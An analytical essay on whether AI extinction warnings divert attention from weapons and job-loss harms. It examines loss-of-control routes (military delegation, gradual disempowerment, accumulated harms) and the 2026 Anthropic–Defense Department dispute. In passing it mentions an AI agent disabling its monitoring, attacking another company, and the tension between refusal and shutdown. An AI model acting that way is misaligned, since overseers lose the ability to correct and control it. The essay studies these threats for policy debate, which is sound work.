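The critics' best example is the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as climate summits put warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. This reply is less convincing for autonomous weapons, because most governments want to limit them by international agreement.

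Even so, the main failures to act on weapons and jobs have other explanations. Russia blocked the word "negotiate" in Geneva because it does not want a weapons treaty. American politicians disagree about how generous unemployment benefits should be, as they did long before ChatGPT. Extinction warnings may have taken up some legislators' time, but there is little sign that they stopped a law that would otherwise have passed.

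A more serious charge is that the warnings produce laws that suit the companies. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. In theory, strict rules could protect existing companies from competition, because a large company can afford auditors, lawyers and elaborate safety tests, while a new competitor cannot.

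The history of the bill Newsom vetoed does not fit this theory well. According to The Nation (2024), the bill applied to very few developers and let them choose their own safety protocols, but technology companies still fought it. The article attributes their opposition to the bill's provisions for outside auditors and whistleblower protection, which would have made the companies keep their promises. California's current law also exempts smaller developers from its main duties, so it is poorly suited to hindering start-ups.

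This does not fully clear the companies. A company can oppose a strict law and welcome a mild one, hoping that legislators will then consider the problem solved. Rules that mostly require disclosure and carry small fines would suit that aim. The record fits this strategy better than it fits Sacks's version of the charge, which is that fear leads to too much regulation.

Critics also suspect a financial motive. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a theory that companies are calling for a slowdown because they want to spend less on a race that none of them can win. The article argues that such theories have distracted people from examining the risk itself. This is a fair point, since a company can profit from a warning whether or not it is true.

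The companies' leaders and staff also talk about risks other than extinction. Dario Amodei has repeatedly warned about job losses, and Trippenbach and colleagues credit statements by AI leaders with making the subject more prominent. People trying to distract the public from present harms would be unlikely to give such warnings. The warnings are weaker evidence against the charge of hype, because a prediction that AI will replace half of junior office staff also advertises the product to their employers.

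### Money and talent

Funding is easier to measure than attention, and early figures did not support the critics' claim that warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's existing harms.

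The grants show that the warnings did not immediately cut off funding. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the warnings. A slower shift in priorities would not show up in figures from 2023. The warnings may also have helped by convincing foundations that AI in general deserved more money.

Talent is the hardest of the four to share, because a student who writes a thesis on controlling superintelligence cannot write one on Lavender at the same time. Price mentions a 2023 Washington Post article about elite universities, such as Stanford, becoming fixated on an AI apocalypse.

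A researcher who chooses to work on AI safety is diverted from present harms only if she would otherwise have worked on them. A labour economist who makes that choice is a loss to research on jobs. But a machine-learning student might otherwise have joined a company and made its models more powerful, in which case her choice takes nothing away from the study of present harms. Since so few people work on AI safety, the total loss is probably small. It could still matter in a narrow specialism, such as testing how military software fails, where a few dozen people would make a difference.

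### The reverse claim

People who worry about extinction sometimes reply that concentrating on present harms delays preparation for worse ones. Newsom's veto supports their argument. According to Swoboda and colleagues, one of his objections was that the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. The veto left California without a law on catastrophic risk until 2026.

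But Newsom also argued that the bill could burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation. Concern about smaller models may have been his real reason or just the one that sounded better. It's unclear what the bill would have achieved, given that the milder law now in force did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

Brookings' advice in July 2025 to put more urgent harms first may be another case. Anyone who followed it lost about a year of preparation, though nobody has shown that a government put off preparing because of it.

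The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) argues that American laws on advanced AI provide for routine oversight but not for responding to a crisis. This gap is real, but it does not show that campaigners against bias or job loss caused it. The distraction argument has the same weakness when critics see a neglected harm and conclude that talk of extinction must be the reason.

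Concern about present harms might even help people prepare for catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children because they think this will create public demand for rules on AI, including rules to prevent catastrophe. The movement could use more supporters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and 200 people. An AI-generated picture of it showed a dense crowd with a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS", but the real signs were more obscure, and one wished for the companies' computer chips to be destroyed.

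The difficulty with this strategy is that voters who demand protection for their jobs may get only that. A law requiring notice of layoffs would not stop an AI agent from disabling its monitoring. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

An independent regulator could deal with both kinds of risk, and the public seems to want one. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that 89 per cent of Britons favour an AI regulator with real enforcement powers. The regulator would have to divide its budget between inspecting the software employers use now and testing models that companies have not yet released.

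## Whether weapons and job loss could themselves lead to loss of control

Some writers think autonomous weapons and job loss could themselves cause a loss of control over AI. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask which risk should come first, because two of them are possible causes of the third. A regulator with a limited budget would also have an easier choice, since work on weapons or job loss would reduce the risk of losing control as well.

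Autonomous weapons and job loss might lead to loss of control in three main ways. Armies could delegate too much to machines, people could lose the economic importance that gives them power, or smaller harms could weaken society until a shock causes it to collapse.

### Delegation in war

The military route has five steps:

1. One army lets machines fire without approval because they react faster than people.
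2. Its rivals do the same so as not to lose.
3. Commanders hand over wider decisions, such as when to retaliate, because people can't keep up with the fighting.
4. An error starts an exchange, and each side's systems respond to the other's.
5. Nobody can stop the exchange before it does irreversible damage.

The start of this chain is the best supported part. Naval guns already fire without human approval, and jamming gives armies a reason to automate further. But an exchange between drones ends when the drones run out, and people would then be back in charge. To count as a loss of control, the outcome would have to be far harder to reverse, so in practice the exchange would probably have to involve nuclear weapons.

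The weakest assumption is therefore that governments would let software take part in nuclear decisions. They have less need to, since a missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, which leaves people some time to decide. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither country can check whether the other is keeping to this.

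Software can still influence a decision that a person formally makes. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. An officer used to approving a program's recommendations within seconds might not have stopped to think.

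Even a nuclear war that began this way would differ from a takeover, because the machines would have no further aim and any survivors could regain control of them.

Autonomous weapons could also make a takeover easier without causing one. Soldiers can refuse orders, so a misaligned AI system could use force more easily in a country whose army no longer needed them. It would still have to gain access to the weapons, and a drone without a network connection would be of little use to it.

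### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. In their view, institutions serve people partly because they rely on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, and AI could end that reliance.

The process would begin with ordinary competition. Firms would replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and firms that kept their workers would lose business. Governments would then replace officials and soldiers. As wages shrank, taxes would come mostly from the owners of AI, so people in power would no longer worry about a strike or a refusal to fight. The owners would use their wealth to get favourable laws, and AI-made media would influence what voters want. People would then have less and less chance of reversing any of this.

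A government that gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages would lose 30 per cent of its revenue while half of all workers were on strike. If taxes on wages supplied only 10 per cent, the same strike would cost it 5 per cent.

This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, so solving misalignment would not be enough to prevent it. But it would take far more job loss than anyone has yet recorded. Even if AI displaced 9 per cent of American workers, as Goldman Sachs expects, the country would still depend on the other 91 per cent.

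The weakest step in the argument is from losing economic leverage to losing political power. Pensioners have little economic leverage, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Oil states are another comparison, because a government funded by oil has less need of its citizens' taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a longer period, found in 2011 that it did not.

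Defenders of the argument can reply that neither comparison is extreme enough. Pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and oil states still need human soldiers and police. If a president ignored an election result in a country run by machines, perhaps nobody's refusal to obey would matter. No such country has ever existed, so the argument is hard to support or dismiss.

Voters could also act before they lost their power, for example by taxing AI more heavily or reserving some official posts for people. But a country that did this alone might fall behind its rivals.

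### Accumulating harms

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms build up and worsen each other until society cannot survive a shock it would once have withstood. In her scenario, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and economic disruption weaken institutions over many years. Cyberattacks on power grids then set off failures that governments can't contain.

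In 2022 Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen made the related argument that existing AI is a risk factor for other existential catastrophes. They focus on how AI affects the spread of information and the balance of power between states, companies and citizens. For example, false stories about vaccines could make it harder to stop a pandemic.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a pandemic that would destroy civilisation if governments handled it badly, and a 10 per cent chance that they would. The risk that civilisation is destroyed is then 0.1 per cent. If AI-made misinformation raises the chance of a bad response to 20 per cent, the risk doubles to 0.2 per cent. Someone who cares only about existential risk would then have a reason to fight misinformation.

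The weakest part of the argument is the claim that society would not recover. Much of Europe was in ruins in 1945 and was prosperous again within 20 years. Covid-19 killed millions of people at a time of widespread mistrust and false information, but governments continued to function. Harm can also lead people to fix weaknesses, as when banks improve their security after a fraud.

Kasirzadeh's argument allows for this, because she is concerned that many systems could weaken at once and cause each other to fail. But the argument is hard to test, since almost any harm could be part of the accumulation and there is no agreed measure of how much harm a society can withstand. It also supports reducing present harms in general more than focusing on weapons or jobs in particular.

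### What the routes do to a ranking

These links weaken the case for a strict ranking, but the risks can still be ranked. Suppose Carla puts the chance of a permanent loss of control at 5 per cent, with 4 percentage points coming from misaligned systems and 1 from mass job loss. This gives her an extra reason to care about job loss. But if she cared only about loss of control, she should still put misalignment first, unless the same effort would remove a share of the risk from job loss more than four times as large as the share it would remove of the risk from misalignment.

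### Shared causes

The three risks could also share causes, even if none leads to another. The usual suggestions are competition, unreliable systems and weak oversight.

Competition is a plausible cause of all three risks. Armies fear having slower weapons than their enemies, firms fear having higher costs than their competitors, and AI companies fear that a rival will release a better model while they are still testing theirs.

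Unreliable systems fit only two. In November 2026 the American firm Vals AI published a test that asked AI models to mark military targets in pictures. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 separate civilians as targets. In satellite photographs of Minab, it marked the school in 69 per cent of responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. These are general-purpose models, so software built for targeting might do better.

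Mistaking a school for a barracks is also a different fault from pursuing an unintended goal. Better image recognition would fix the first but could leave an agent just as willing to attack another company. Greater reliability raises the risk of job loss, however, because a firm is more likely to replace its clerks with software that rarely makes mistakes.

Weak oversight contributed to the bombing in Minab and to the attack on Hugging Face. It explains little about job loss, because a firm that replaces its clerks usually does so deliberately.

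### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how these causes work in practice. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department, which wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose.

On 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive refused to allow Anthropic's models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He objected to the weapons on the grounds that today's models are not reliable enough and that proper safeguards don't exist. He did not object to them in principle. He called partially autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" too. He added that the department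 had not accepted his offer to work together on reliability.

The next day, Trump and Pete Hegseth announced that they would drop Anthropic as a government supplier. Hegseth then formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), this was the first public use of the label against an American company under a law meant to stop foreign sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

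In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she accepted that the department could choose another supplier but found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising it.

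On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive.

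Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had passed the law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

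The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. By 11 September, with the case unresolved, the department was already preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

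Both sides were worried about control. Anthropic feared that a weapon might kill the wrong people with nobody there to stop it, while the department feared that a company could stop a weapon that the department's commanders needed. Anthropic therefore sees a refusal trained into the model as a safeguard, and the department sees it as a fault.

The best argument for the department's position is that elected governments, unlike companies, are accountable for the use of force. Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions, but his supporters would say a manufacturer can still refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe.

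The evidence on competition is mixed. Anthropic's executives have said that the designation could cost the company billions of dollars, which might make other companies hesitate to refuse. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published principles in July stating that its contracts with the department allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". If that description is accurate, the department has accepted a similar limit from one of Anthropic's main rivals.

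The dispute supports only the first step in the argument that military use of AI could lead to loss of control. The department wanted the right to use AI for any lawful purpose, which does not show that it planned a fully autonomous weapon, let alone one with a role in nuclear decisions.

### Proposals for joint work

If the risks share causes, researchers might make more progress by working on them together. Two recent studies measured such collaboration and found it rare. Both compare AI safety, which includes research on misalignment, with AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased software and poor working conditions.

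In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences, then mapped who had written papers together. In 83.1 per cent of the collaborations they counted, both authors worked in the same field. If authors had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about half. More than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields came from 5 per cent of the papers, so the fields could separate further if a few people left.

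The 83.1 per cent figure probably exaggerates the divide. The study's percentages match a calculation that leaves out authors who had worked in both fields, and these made up 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers. However, an author needed only one keyword from each field to count as having worked in both, so some of them may do little to connect the two.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined what researchers wrote rather than whom they worked with. It covered 3,555 papers, about half from each field. A language model scored each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

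About 95 per cent of the ethics and safety papers did little to connect the two fields or reject the other field's approach. Of the rest, 72 combined some ideas without discussing the disagreements, and 32 rejected the other field's approach. The other 59 looked for common ground while being open about disagreements, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side, though this was rare in both fields.

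They call the 95 per cent "disengagement", which makes it sound more deliberate than it may be, because someone writing about fairer loan decisions has little reason to discuss superintelligence. They checked 272 papers themselves but changed some of their scores after reading the model's reasons, so their final agreement with the model is not fully independent evidence.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not try to merge the two communities or their values. They propose joint work on five problems:

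- what tests of AI systems can and cannot prove;
- how safeguards for one purpose interfere with safeguards for another;
- how freely companies should release models, given the dangers of both misuse and concentrated power;
- whether AI systems that are safe individually remain safe together;
- how public oversight can restrain a race between developers.

Whether safe systems remain safe together matters for the military route, because two armies could each test their weapons thoroughly without learning how those weapons would react to each other. Only six of the papers that engaged with or drew on the other field discussed such problems. Researchers in both fields largely agree that racing to compete undermines precautions, but they disagree about whether developers and states can make credible, enforceable promises to cooperate.

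### Remedies that do not transfer

A critic can accept all these connections and still want separate programmes, because a measure that addresses one risk may leave the others in place. For example, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not align AI models, and translators could still lose their jobs to models that were aligned.

Some remedies work against each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups. More reliable AI would make fewer mistakes in war, but it would also give armies and employers more reason to use it. If reliability were Anthropic's only objection to fully autonomous weapons, the research that Amodei offered to do with the Pentagon could eventually remove that objection.

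Obedience creates a similar conflict. A model that always follows its operators' orders is easier to correct, but it will also help carry out a massacre if they order one. Developers could build the model to refuse unlawful orders, which could prevent the massacre, but they would then have to make sure it still lets them switch it off.

Slowing the development of AI might reduce all three risks. It would give workers more time to adjust, armies more time to test their software and researchers more time to study misalignment. It would also delay any benefits from AI.
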